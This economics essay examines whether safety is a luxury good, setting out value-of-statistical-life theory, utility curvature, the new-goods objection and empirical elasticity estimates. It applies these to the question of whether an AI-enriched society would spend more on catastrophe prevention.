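# Safety as a luxury good: whether AI-driven wealth raises societies' spending on catastrophe prevention

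## What it means for safety to be a luxury good

Some economists who study long-run growth argue that safety is a luxury good, meaning that people and countries spend a rising share of their income on it as they get richer. If that is right, a very rich society would put a far larger share of its resources into preventing deaths and disasters than a poor one, and it might hold back technologies that endanger it. The argument matters for AI because AI may both make countries much richer and expose them to new dangers. If AI made a country ten times richer and its government cared about the same things as before, would it spend more than ten times as much on preventing pandemics or nuclear war?

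Real income per head in the United States doubled over 40 years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. At that pace, a tenfold rise would take about 130 years. Some AI scenarios involve much larger increases, including one considered by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones in which consumption rises 50-fold.

Jones is also one of the main economists behind the argument. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) showed that under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, which leads a society to put safety ahead of further growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) applied the idea to human extinction in *Existential Risk and Growth*, writing that "Safety is a luxury." On this view, a society could neglect a danger today and take it very seriously later because it has become richer, even if its preferences stay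 the same. Economists call this a wealth effect.

### Necessities and luxuries

The income elasticity of a good is the percentage change in spending on it when income rises by 1%. Suppose a household's income rises by 10%, from $50,000 to $55,000 a year, and it adjusts three parts of its budget as follows.

| | Spending before | Spending after | Income elasticity | Budget share before | Budget share after |
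|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | $10,000 | $10,500 | 0.5 | 20% | 19.1% |
| Furniture | $1,000 | $1,100 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Foreign travel | $2,000 | $2,400 | 2 | 4% | 4.4% |

All three are normal goods, because the household spends more on each as its income rises. Food is a necessity. Its income elasticity is between 0 and 1, so spending on it grows more slowly than income and its share of the budget shrinks. Foreign travel is a luxury, with an elasticity above 1 and a growing share. Furniture is on the boundary between the two, with an elasticity of 1 and a constant share. The LibreTexts chapter *The income elasticity of demand* gives equivalent definitions by elasticity and by budget share.

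Poor people may want safety badly but buy little of it because they must first pay for food and rent. Calling safety a luxury good therefore does not imply that it is frivolous.

Safety is a luxury good if spending on it rises faster than income, which is a stronger claim than that rich countries spend more on safety. Suppose a country with an income of $1 trillion spends $1 billion of it, or 0.1%, on preventing catastrophes, and its income then rises tenfold. If the income elasticity of this spending stays constant, spending grows by a factor of 10 raised to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the country ends up spending about $3.2 billion, more than three times as much as before, but only 0.03% of its income. With an elasticity of 1, it spends $10 billion and the share stays at 0.1%. Prevention is a luxury only if the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 1.5,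 for example, the country spends about $32 billion, or 0.32% of its income.

### Putting a number on safety

Economists mostly measure the value of safety using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total amount people would pay to remove small risks that add up to one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. On average, this would prevent one death in the group. Together the group would pay $10 million, so the VSL is $10 million.

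The figure is not the price of anyone's life, and it does not measure what people would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The EPA once proposed dropping the term because it misleads people, and instead quoting a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the example above, that price is $10.

The VSL also has an income elasticity. According to the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, an elasticity of 1 means that the VSL should grow by 2% a year if real GDP does. At that elasticity, the people in the example would each pay $1,000 instead of $100 if their country were ten times richer, and the VSL would be $100 million. It would be about $316 million at an elasticity of 1.5 and about $32 million at 0.5.

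The usual explanation for why the elasticity might be above 1 starts with marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from a little more consumption. An extra $1,000 a year matters far more to a poor family than to a millionaire. The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a person who consumes ten times as much gets a tenth as much satisfaction from an extra dollar. When γ is 2, they get a hundredth as much. When γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

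Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. Hall and Jones (2005), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, point out that each added year brings as much satisfaction as the years before it. So as people get richer, a dollar's worth of goods means less to them, while a year of life means at least as much as before. Jones (2013), in a short summary of this research, asked whether a well-off person would most value another flat-screen TV, another smartphone, or more days to enjoy what they already have.

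### Willingness, spending and safety

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that richer people are willing to pay more for safety, that they do spend more on it, and that they are safer.

A person can be willing to pay for something that nobody offers, or that a government fails to provide. Hall and Jones set aside the institutions that finance American health care and calculated what the nation ought to spend, given what its people want. A country may actually spend less or more than that. Spending can also stall when nothing is left worth buying. Hall and Jones note that if it were technologically impossible to live past 100, health spending would stop rising at that point, however much people wanted to live longer. Spending on catastrophe prevention could stall for the same reason, since a country that has found every dangerous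 asteroid has little reason to buy more telescopes to look for them.

Not all spending on safety appears in a budget. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner gives up some consumption to lower the risk of catastrophe, either by paying for services such as pandemic detection or by banning a risky production method. A ban may cost the public a good deal in forgone income even if it costs the treasury almost nothing. A full account of what a society spends on safety has to include this lost income as well as direct spending.

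Being safer means having a lower hazard rate, which is the chance per year (or, for some authors, per month) that a catastrophe happens. Hazards add up over time. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of a catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen again.

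More safety spending lowers the hazard rate only if nothing else raises it by more. New technology may well do so, and a country could spend ten times as much on biosecurity as it did when it was poor and still face a greater chance of an engineered pandemic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that other inventions lower risk directly, as vaccines do for plagues. A country might therefore become safer as it grows richer because protection improved, even if its people valued safety no more than before. So a falling death rate in rich countries is, on its own, weak evidence that safety is a luxury good.

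### Protection for one person and prevention for everybody

A person who wants a safer car can buy one. The EPA gives car safety options and smoke detectors as examples of purchases that economists can use to estimate what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying. The buyer pays and gets most of the benefit, so when buyers become richer and want more safety, sales should rise without any government decision.

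Nobody can buy a lower chance of nuclear war in this way. A rich person can build a bunker, which may improve that person's odds if war comes but does not make war less likely. Preventing the war is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. So is stopping a pandemic at its source. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, describes the survival of the species as a global public good, since one country's efforts to reduce the danger benefit every other country.

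Suppose a disease-surveillance programme would lower everyone's yearly risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, in a country of 10 million people, at a cost of $500 million a year. If each person values that reduction at $100, the programme is worth $1 billion a year, and a tax of $50 a head would leave everyone better off. But a citizen buying it alone would pay $500 million for a benefit of $100. If the country were ten times richer and each person valued the reduction at $1,000, the case for the tax would be much stronger. Buying the programme alone would still be far from worthwhile for any citizen, and each would still have a reason to let others pay.

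### The argument in six premises

The argument from "richer people value their lives more" to "a country enriched by AI would protect itself from catastrophe" depends on six premises, and each can be false even if the other five are true.

1. Wealth raises the value of life relative to consumption. This is the claim about diminishing returns, and it depends on curvature. A good deal of theory rests on it. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell lists several well-known papers that take growing concern for health and safety as a premise, his own work with Aschenbrenner among them, and warns that it is not an inevitable result of getting rich. New products could keep giving people fresh reasons to want money, in which case an extra dollar would not lose its value so fast.

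2. Measured behaviour agrees. Economists can observe what people accept in higher wages for riskier jobs, or what they pay for equipment such as helmets, and they can ask people in surveys what they would pay for a hypothetical reduction in risk. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* describes both methods. To support the luxury claim in its full form, the measurements have to show willingness to pay rising faster than income. An elasticity of 0.8 would mean that rich people pay more for safety but that it takes up a smaller share of what they have.

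3. The effect extends to rare collective catastrophes. Wages and helmets reveal how people treat small, familiar risks to themselves. A pandemic that kills a tenth of the population is unfamiliar, and it strikes everyone at once. What people would pay to reduce risks that affect everybody can differ from what they would pay to protect only their own household, as the EPA Science Advisory Board's *SAB Report* acknowledged, and the board thought the research too thin to say how values should change to allow for people's concern for others. The kind of catastrophe matters as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some economists treat a disaster as a proportional cut in everyone's consumption, say 20%. In those models the share of consumption that people will give up to avoid the disaster is the same at every level of wealth, so the wealth effect disappears. The luxury argument needs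 catastrophes that take lives.

4. Institutions turn the demand into spending. Since no one can buy prevention alone, the wish for it has to pass through parliaments, budgets and agreements between states. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture gives reasons to expect losses on the way. A government that prevents a catastrophe has nothing to show for it, because success consists in nothing happening, whereas voters can see a response to a crisis. And a voter gains almost nothing by learning about dangers that one vote will hardly affect.

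5. Income from AI reaches those who would pay. "Ten times richer" describes an average. The gains might go mainly to the owners of a few companies, or to a few countries, while the typical taxpayer's income barely moves. Whether prevention grows then depends on what those owners and countries want, and on how much of their income governments can tax. A treasury that collects little of the new wealth cannot spend it on vaccines, however strongly the public might favour doing so.

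6. The spending arrives before the hazards do. It takes years to train inspectors and negotiate treaties, and a country has to notice that it is rich, and in danger, before it starts. Suppose the yearly hazard is 1% and a society spends 30 years growing rich enough to act. By the formula that Gan uses, it has a 26% chance of suffering the catastrophe before the first additional dollar goes to prevention. If AI compresses the growth into five years, that figure falls to about 5%, provided the hazard stays at 1%. If AI also pushes the hazard up to 6% a year, five years are enough to bring it back to 26%.

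## Why the value of life can rise faster than income

The claim that people value their lives more, relative to what they consume, as they get richer comes from a short piece of algebra. The value-of-life ratio is what a person would pay for one more year of life divided by what they consume in a year. Someone who consumes $50,000 a year and has a ratio of 5 values another year at $250,000. With 40 years left, that adds up to $10 million, the VSL in the EPA's example. The luxury argument requires the ratio to rise as consumption grows, because if it stays at 5, the value of life grows only as fast as consumption.

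### The formula

Write u(c) for the utility, or satisfaction, that a person gets in a year from consuming c, and set the utility of being dead at zero. A year of life is then worth u(c). That is an amount of utility, not of money, so divide it by u′(c), the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Dividing again by c gives the ratio:

value-of-life ratio = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Jones uses a utility function that is common in economics, with constant curvature γ:

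u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

With this function, u′(c) is c^(−γ), and the ratio becomes:

value-of-life ratio = ū · c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

When γ is exactly 1, utility is ū + ln c, and the ratio is also ū + ln c.

The constant ū ("u-bar") sets how good it is to be alive at all. In most of economics it makes no difference, because adding the same utility to every option does not change which one people choose. It matters when people can spend money to live longer. When γ is 2, for example, the rest of the utility function is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so without ū life would be worse than death however rich a person was.

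With a ū of 6, utility is 6 − 1/c. It is 5 when consumption is 1, 5.5 when consumption is 2 and 5.9 when consumption is 10, but it never reaches 6. Utility has a ceiling like this whenever γ is above 1. Utility is still negative when consumption is below a sixth of a unit, but Jones considers that level too low to matter in practice.

The table takes today's consumption as 1 and chooses ū so that the ratio starts at 5 in every row.

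| Curvature | ū | Ratio today | Ratio at double consumption | Ratio at ten times consumption | Growth in the dollar value of a year of life at ten times consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 6-fold |
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 5 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 15-fold |
| γ = 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 59 | 118-fold |

The dollar value of a year of life rises in all three rows. With a γ of 0.5, it rises more slowly than consumption, so the ratio of that value to consumption falls toward 2. With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises slowly but without limit, even though utility has no ceiling. With a γ of 2, it rises much faster. A person who consumes ten times as much then has only slightly more utility (5.9 instead of 5), but an extra dollar adds only a hundredth as much utility as before, so giving up dollars for safety hurts much less. To remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing a year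 of life, this person would give up 0.5% of that year's consumption at today's level and about 5.6% at ten times that level.

The ratio also compares what rich people gain from extra days of life with what they gain from consuming more each day. Consuming 1% more raises a year's utility by 0.2% when the ratio is 5, but by less than 0.02% when it is 59. Living 1% longer, by contrast, adds about 1% to lifetime utility at any income.

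A lot therefore depends on γ. Jones reports that research on asset prices and labour supply points to a γ above 1, and often above 1.5. Most research on how people spread their spending over time also implies a γ above 1, but a few studies imply a value below 1.

### From the value of life to a budget share

Hall and Jones applied this reasoning to American health care. In the simplest version of their model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by utility per year, and people divide their income between health care, which lengthens life, and everything else. The best division follows a simple rule:

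health spending / other consumption = health elasticity × value-of-life ratio

The health elasticity is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. Suppose it is 0.04, close to the 0.044 that Hall and Jones fitted to American data in a 2004 draft. With a ratio of 5, people should spend 20 cents on health for every dollar of other consumption, or about 17% of their total spending. If γ is 2, doubling other consumption raises the ratio to 11 and the best health share to 31%. If γ is 0.5, the same doubling lowers the share to 14%.

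This example holds the health elasticity fixed, but medicine has diminishing returns too. According to Hall and Jones, the health share rises only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than the returns to health spending.

To see which would be stronger, they built a fuller model with 20 age groups and ran it from 1950 to 2050. They estimated how much health spending lowers death rates at each age, assuming that spending and medical technology together explain two thirds of the fall in deaths other than accidents and homicides. For young children and middle-aged people, 10% more spending cuts the death rate by roughly 2% to 4%. For the very old, the reduction is only 0.4%. They set γ at 2, based on research about saving, asset prices and labour supply, and chose ū so that people in their late thirties had a VSL of $3 million in 2000, which is near the low end of published estimates.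 They assumed that income per person would keep growing by 2.31% a year.

In most of their nine runs, which they call "illustrative and suggestive", the best health share for the United States exceeds 30% by 2050, about twice the actual share in 2000. The runs range from 23% to 45%. Raising the VSL mainly raises the best share throughout the period. With a VSL of $5 million, it was already 28% in 2000. The curvature of utility, γ, mainly determines how steeply the share climbs. With a γ of 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic, the best share falls over time because the returns to medicine diminish faster than extra consumption loses its value.

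The best share of income to spend on catastrophe prevention could fall as it does in that last run, even if the value of life rises faster than income. Hall and Jones could estimate the returns to medicine from 50 years of mortality data, but nobody has a similar record of nuclear wars to compare with spending on preventing them. High spending may also buy little extra safety. In Hall and Jones's runs, large differences in spending change life expectancy very little, and it reaches only about 81 or 82 years in 2050.

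### What if there is always something new to buy?

All of this treats consumption as a single quantity, which Trammell thinks is a mistake. In the recorded talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that utility approaches a ceiling as people acquire more horses. Yet a middle-class person in a rich country today is plausibly better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. New kinds of goods can lift the ceiling, so utility depends on which goods exist as well as on how much people consume.

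In his model, people spread their spending evenly over all available products, and each product has its own diminishing returns. The value of an extra dollar then depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the number of products both double, an extra dollar is worth the same as before.

In this model, the value-of-life ratio also depends only on consumption per product. The next table applies the earlier example (a γ of 2 and a starting ratio of 5) to each product separately. In every row, total consumption is ten times today's.

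| Growth in the number of products | Consumption per product (today = 1) | Value-of-life ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 59 |
| 2-fold | 5 | 29 |
| 5-fold | 2 | 11 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 5 |
| 20-fold | 0.5 | 2 |

If the number of products grows as fast as consumption, the value of life only keeps pace with consumption, and safety is not a luxury. If the number of products grows faster, the value of life falls relative to consumption. Trammell notes that the VSL itself could fall if new goods raise the value of an extra dollar by a larger factor than they raise the value of being alive. In the example, the VSL falls if consumption doubles while the number of products quadruples. Utility rises 3.2-fold, but an extra dollar becomes worth four times as much, so the dollar value of a year of life drops by a fifth.

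The objection also weakens the case for setting γ at 2. According to Trammell, investors behave as if they were very averse to risk, which suggests a high γ, but they also save a good deal despite expecting to be richer later, which suggests a low one. New products could explain both. Extra consumption may lose its value quickly this year, while money saved for 30 years keeps its value because there will be new things to spend it on. Trammell concludes, in a paper abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that standard growth models overstate how much growth will shift people from consumption to other goods.

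In the talk, Trammell applies this to the link between wealth and extinction risk that Aschenbrenner proposed in an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. In that model, rich people spend heavily on reducing the risk because further consumption is worth almost nothing to them. New products would give them other ways to enjoy their wealth. Trammell adds that people who care most about the long-run future may therefore want to slow the introduction of such products, at least for a while, even though they are a main source of rising welfare in his model.

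### Measuring utility with interest rates

Trammell also devised a way to check how fast utility has grown without assuming a particular utility function. The VSL equals a person's remaining lifetime utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar, so multiplying the VSL by the utility of an extra dollar gives remaining lifetime utility.

Economists can estimate the VSL, and interest rates reveal how fast people expect an extra dollar to lose its value. Someone who is content to lend $1 now for $1.05 next year must expect a dollar to be worth about 5% less to them by then, apart from any impatience. This gives the formula:

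growth in lifetime utility = growth in the VSL + rate of impatience − interest rate

The method needs no measure of inflation or of real consumption, and it automatically includes the effect of new goods.

Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* applies this method to young American men from 1940 to 1980, using VSL estimates by the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn and the returns on short-term government debt. It estimates that the utility of these men's lives more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, even if they were not impatient at all. A conventional calculation, with logarithmic utility and official consumption figures, gives a rise of 29%. The gap between the two estimates narrows but remains if the VSL grew only half as fast as consumption. It also remains if people could earn a safe 7% a year, far more than they actually could.

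He lists five possible explanations, of which at least one must be true:

- Utility grew much faster than economists think. Trammell takes this as evidence that new products made life better while keeping extra dollars valuable. If so, economic growth is worth more than economists usually suppose, but there is less reason to expect it to keep increasing people's concern for safety.
- The VSL grew much more slowly than the estimates suggest. Safety may then never have been much of a luxury.
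- People became more averse to death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives were, for instance because they stopped believing in heaven. In that case culture caused part of the rise in the VSL, and a further rise in income might not have the same effect.
- People came to see risks as larger, compared with their true size. Miners might have demanded higher pay because they had learned how dangerous coal mining was, or had come to exaggerate the danger, and not because they valued safety more.
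- Extra dollars lost their value much faster than savers expected, decade after decade. Savers may have been guarding against another depression that never came. This fits the standard theory best, since extra consumption did lose its value quickly. But it also suggests that the United States was lucky, and that future growth is less certain than its record implies.

Trammell thinks the gap is too large for any one of these explanations to account for alone, and he now considers each a little more likely. The estimates he uses show the VSL growing faster than consumption between 1940 and 1980, as the luxury argument predicts, but his method puts the cause in doubt. If the VSL rose mainly because life got better, rather than because extra goods became nearly worthless, its future growth depends on what people invent.

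The method is fragile, however. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, extended it to 2024 and found that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional methods show it roughly doubling. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility instead fell by more than half. In an early version of their results, lifetime utility also fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, a period for which they had to combine VSL figures from two sources.

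### An economy full of new goods made by AI

How much AI-driven wealth raises the value of safety depends on whether AI produces far more of today's goods or invents new ones. If robots built ten times as many houses and cars and nothing new appeared, people would consume far more of each product and would soon prefer extra safety to another car. If AI systems also designed thousands of new products that people badly wanted, the value of life relative to income might barely change. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, guesses that the utility people can get from today's goods has an upper limit, that future goods could take them beyond it, and that new goods have already taken people past earlier limits many times.

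Measured income would not distinguish well between these two futures. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it every year. Someone then invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by only 1% a year. People are better off, but as their spending shifts to quartets, GDP growth falls towards 1%. So the value of life after a tenfold rise in GDP could be very different depending on which goods accounted for the rise.

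One reply to the objection is that new goods also make life more worth keeping. If consumption and the number of products both grow tenfold, the ratio stays at 5. Safety then keeps the same share of the budget, so it is no longer a luxury and the luxury argument fails, but people will still pay ten times as much for the same reduction in risk.

Another reply is that new products keep money valuable only if people have to pay for them. A free product, as software often is, makes life better without giving people a new use for their money. In the first example, a free service that raised ū from 6 to 7 would raise the ratio from 5 to 6 at today's consumption, and from 59 to 69 at ten times that level. If AI makes most new goods almost free, the luxury effect could be stronger. But Trammell points out that spending tends to move to whatever is still scarce. For example, anyone can read the *Canterbury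 Tales* online for free, and people spend their money on new books instead.

Some new goods also save lives. Trammell and Jones mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. He could not have bought an antibiotic at any price, because none existed. AI may invent better vaccines and ways of detecting new diseases. Rich societies would then have more safety to buy, and the diminishing returns that hold down spending in Hall and Jones's model would set in more slowly.

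Finally, television and jet travel spread during the decades for which Costa and Kahn measured the VSL, so their estimates already include the effect of a growing range of things to buy. Trammell accepts that concern for health and safety has tended to rise with income in the past. If the value of life outpaced income despite those inventions, then for AI to reverse the pattern, attractive new goods would have to appear faster, relative to total consumption, than they did in the twentieth century.

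## How much more people pay for safety as they get richer

The theory behind the luxury argument predicts that the VSL rises faster than income. Economists have tested this many times, mostly using surveys or data on pay in dangerous jobs. For rich countries, most estimates of the income elasticity lie between 0.5 and 1. A few studies have produced much higher estimates. Several of these follow one country through years of growth, which is closer to what would happen if AI made a country richer.

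### Dangerous jobs and hypothetical questions

Suppose two jobs require the same skills, but one kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. If the riskier job pays $900 a year more, 10,000 workers together accept $9 million for one extra expected death, so the VSL is $9 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use data on thousands of workers to estimate how much pay depends on schooling, age, occupation and other factors, then attribute the remaining pay gap between safe and risky industries to the danger.

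The method uses real decisions, but *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) describes several things that can distort its estimates. People who mind danger least take the riskiest jobs, so the pay in those jobs understates what most people would demand. Able workers earn more and also tend to choose safer work, which hides part of the premium for danger if the researcher cannot observe ability. Other errors push the estimate up. Dangerous jobs also cause injuries, and when Costa and Kahn controlled for non-fatal accidents in their 1980 data, the premium for deadly risk fell by about a quarter.

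Poor data on workplace deaths also bias estimates toward zero, and few countries outside the United States have good data. Researchers and journals distort the estimates further when they withhold results that look implausible. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found that researchers elsewhere tend to use American figures as a guide to what is reasonable. Some published estimates are negative, meaning that more dangerous work paid less.

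Surveys don't rely on labour-market data. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, point out that researchers can match a survey to the risk and population that a policy concerns, but must design it carefully to get valid answers, because respondents have to understand the hypothetical scenario.

Many survey respondents apparently do not adjust what they would pay for safety in proportion to the size of the risk reduction. A person who would pay $100 to avoid a small risk should pay nearly $200 to avoid one twice as large. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found that the value of a statistical life (VSL) in surveys falls by about 0.4% when the risk reduction is 1% larger, so people offered twice the protection would pay only about 50% more. The VSL was also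 roughly four to seven times as high when surveys asked how much money people would accept to bear a risk instead of how much they would pay to avoid it.

Surveys can cover some of the dangers that matter for catastrophe prevention. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* compares the value of a statistical life (VSL) for job accidents with VSLs for contagious diseases, natural disasters and human-caused disasters such as nuclear accidents. The VSLs for diseases and disasters don't differ significantly from the one for job accidents, but the margins of error are several million dollars wide.

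### Estimates of 1 or less

Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of deadly risks from ten countries and put the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about 0.5 to 0.6. According to Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, US agencies typically assumed that a 1% rise in real income would raise the VSL by 0.4% to 0.6%. If an elasticity of 0.55 held for a tenfold rise in income, the VSL would grow only 3.5-fold, which means it would fall by almost two thirds relative to income.

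Viscusi and Masterman later assembled 953 estimates from 68 wage studies, 43 of them American. They compared estimates from the same study for groups with different incomes. The income elasticity was 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 in the other 13 countries. They attribute much of this gap to income, because the elasticity is higher where people are poorer.

Masterman and Viscusi found a similar pattern in surveys. Their main sample has 937 estimates from 76 studies in 23 countries, and they added 208 more from low- and middle-income countries. The average elasticity is close to 1, but it drops to between 0.65 and 0.80 after they adjust for age, the size of the risk and other differences between the studies. The elasticity is about 1 for poorer countries and about 0.55 for richer ones.

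The OECD's still larger analysis covers 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, including both wage studies and surveys. Its main estimates of the elasticity are between 1.0 and 1.1. The simplest model has a confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.55, so it is unclear from these data whether the VSL rises faster or more slowly than income. The elasticity estimates range from −0.6 to 1.5 among rich countries alone and from about 1.2 to 2.1 among low- and middle-income countries. The OECD recommends using an elasticity of 1 and checking the results with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for the others.

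The elasticity should be higher among the poor, because a low elasticity implies that they would pay more for safety than most of them could spare. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation used a VSL of $9.6 million, when national income per head was $57,900. At that value, an average American would pay $960, or 1.7% of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone with an income of $1,000 would pay $126 to avoid the same risk. That is more than a tenth of their income, and few people that poor could spare it after buying food. With an elasticity of 1, they would pay about $17.

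With an elasticity of 1.5, by contrast, this person would pay only about $2, which corresponds to a VSL of about $22,000. Someone at this income with more than 22 years of work left would then have a VSL below their future wages. Hammitt and Robinson note that high elasticities can produce VSLs below expected future earnings, which conflicts with standard theory. So a single elasticity, whether high or low, probably does not describe the whole range of incomes.

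### Estimates above 1

Costa and Kahn estimated the VSL for every tenth year from 1940 to 1980, using census records of American men aged 18 to 45 who worked full-time and official death rates by industry. In 1990 prices, the VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980. That implies an elasticity of 1.5 or 1.7 with respect to national income per head, depending on the form of the wage equation.

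The paper's best evidence that people wanted more safety is that the price and quantity of safety rose together. Deaths at work fell sharply over these 40 years, mainly because individual industries became safer, not because workers moved to safer ones. The pay premium for dangerous work grew over the same period. If people's demand for safety had stayed the same, the premium should have shrunk, because they would have cared less about each further improvement.

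Costa and Kahn regard their figures as a lower bound on the growth in the VSL, since several of the known biases were probably larger in 1980 than in 1940. But their estimates come from only five data points, and the confidence intervals are 0.9 to 2.1 for the lower estimate and 1.3 to 2.1 for the higher one. Using the men's own wages instead of national income hardly changes the estimates, but it widens the intervals to include values well below 1.

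*Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life* (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, 2011) also finds high elasticities, using a very different method. It uses five waves of a survey that interviews the same American workers repeatedly, which makes it possible to remove lasting differences between people, such as ability, that other wage studies can miss. It estimates the extra pay for dangerous work at different points in the wage distribution. The elasticity averages about 1.4 and falls from about 2.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers to about 1.2 for the highest-paid tenth, so the VSL rises faster than income even for the highest paid.

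In 2000 the economists James Hammitt, Jin-Tan Liu and Jin-Long Liu circulated a draft on Taiwan called *Survival is a Luxury Good*. The published version, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022), concluded that it is not.

Their data cover more than 10,000 workers a year from 1982 to 1997, when the estimated VSL rose fivefold and average household earnings rose by 60%. Comparing these two trends directly gives an income elasticity between 2 and 5. Using GDP per head as the measure of income gives lower figures, some as low as 1.3, because it grew 2.7-fold over the same period.

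Hammitt and colleagues then argued that the direct comparison is misleading. In any given year, workers choose among jobs, and the more dangerous ones pay more. Over time, the extra pay for each unit of risk grew. But that extra pay also depends on employers' costs, and workers change jobs in response to it. The average extra pay is therefore a poor guide to how much more a given person would pay for safety after becoming richer.

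To correct for this, they predicted how risky a job each worker would choose, given characteristics such as age, schooling and household income. They used the bonus for danger at that level of risk on that year's menu as the worker's VSL, then compared the VSLs of workers with the same predicted risk but different household incomes. The elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They point out that Costa and Kahn's estimate is open to the same criticism.

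The correction may remove too much. In 1982, the standard deviation of household income in the Taiwanese sample was about two thirds of the average, so differences between households in a single year were large compared with the 60% growth over the whole period. The corrected estimate combines both kinds of variation, and it probably reflects the gap between rich and poor households more than growth. It also depends on the assumption that workers' preferences stayed the same for 16 years.

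Repeated surveys have not settled how fast the VSL rises with income. Researchers who asked similar questions in Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016 found growth in the VSL that implied an income elasticity of 3. In the Czech Republic, two identical surveys five years apart implied an elasticity of about 0.77.

### Richer people and richer times

Standard theory does not distinguish between being richer than one's neighbour and being richer than one's grandparents. Hammitt and colleagues suggest several reasons why the elasticity measured between people might still differ from the elasticity measured over time. As a country develops, new industries such as microelectronics offer safe work and good careers. A steelworks then has to raise wages to keep its staff, and part of the rise compensates them for poor prospects rather than danger. The workforce in Taiwan also grew older, and the VSL tends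 to increase until the late forties. Both changes would make the elasticity over time look too high. But workers in a newly rich country may not yet realise that they can trade pay for safety, which would make it look too low.

Better medicine can also make people willing to pay more for safety. Costa and Kahn note that a young worker has more to lose from a fatal accident when old age is longer and more enjoyable. Between 1940 and 1980, the chance that a 65-year-old American would die within a year fell from 3% to 2%. If economic growth paid for the better medicine, the resulting increase in willingness to pay is an effect of wealth, but a comparison between richer and poorer workers in the same year would miss most of it.

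Changing attitudes to death may also explain part of the rise in the VSL over time, as Trammell suggests. If AI made a country rich in ten years, attitudes would have less time to change, so past trends could overstate how much the VSL would grow.

In comparisons between people, random errors in measuring income make the VSL appear less responsive to income than it is. Surveys often measure income badly, and someone's pay this year may be a poor guide to what they expect to earn over a lifetime.

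The OECD tried to isolate changes over time within countries and got an elasticity of 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8. Only a few countries have enough studies from different years. In its data from 2009 to 2023, VSL estimates fell by about $130,000 to $160,000 a year among studies with similar methods and national incomes. Changes in research practice could explain the decline, but it is some evidence against the idea that long-run growth raises the VSL much faster than comparisons between countries suggest.

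### The conflict with theory

The formula for the value of a year of life also determines its elasticity:

elasticity = γ + 1 / value-of-life ratio

When a year of life is worth 5 times a year's consumption, consuming 1% more makes the year 0.2% more enjoyable and an extra dollar γ% less valuable, so the dollar value of the year rises by (γ + 0.2)%. If the measured elasticity is 1, meaning that this value rises by 1% when consumption does, then γ is 0.8. If γ stayed at 0.8 as people got richer, a year of life would still be worth only 5 times a year's consumption.

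The table applies this formula to the main estimates. It assumes that the VSL and the value of a year of life have the same elasticity, which is reasonable if incomes rise by the same percentage at every age. The last column also assumes that the elasticity stays constant.

| Estimate | Evidence | Elasticity | Implied γ, at a ratio of 5 | Growth in the VSL if income rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
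| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | Wages | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3- to 5-fold |
| Masterman and Viscusi, richer countries | Surveys | 0.55 | 0.35 | 3.5-fold |
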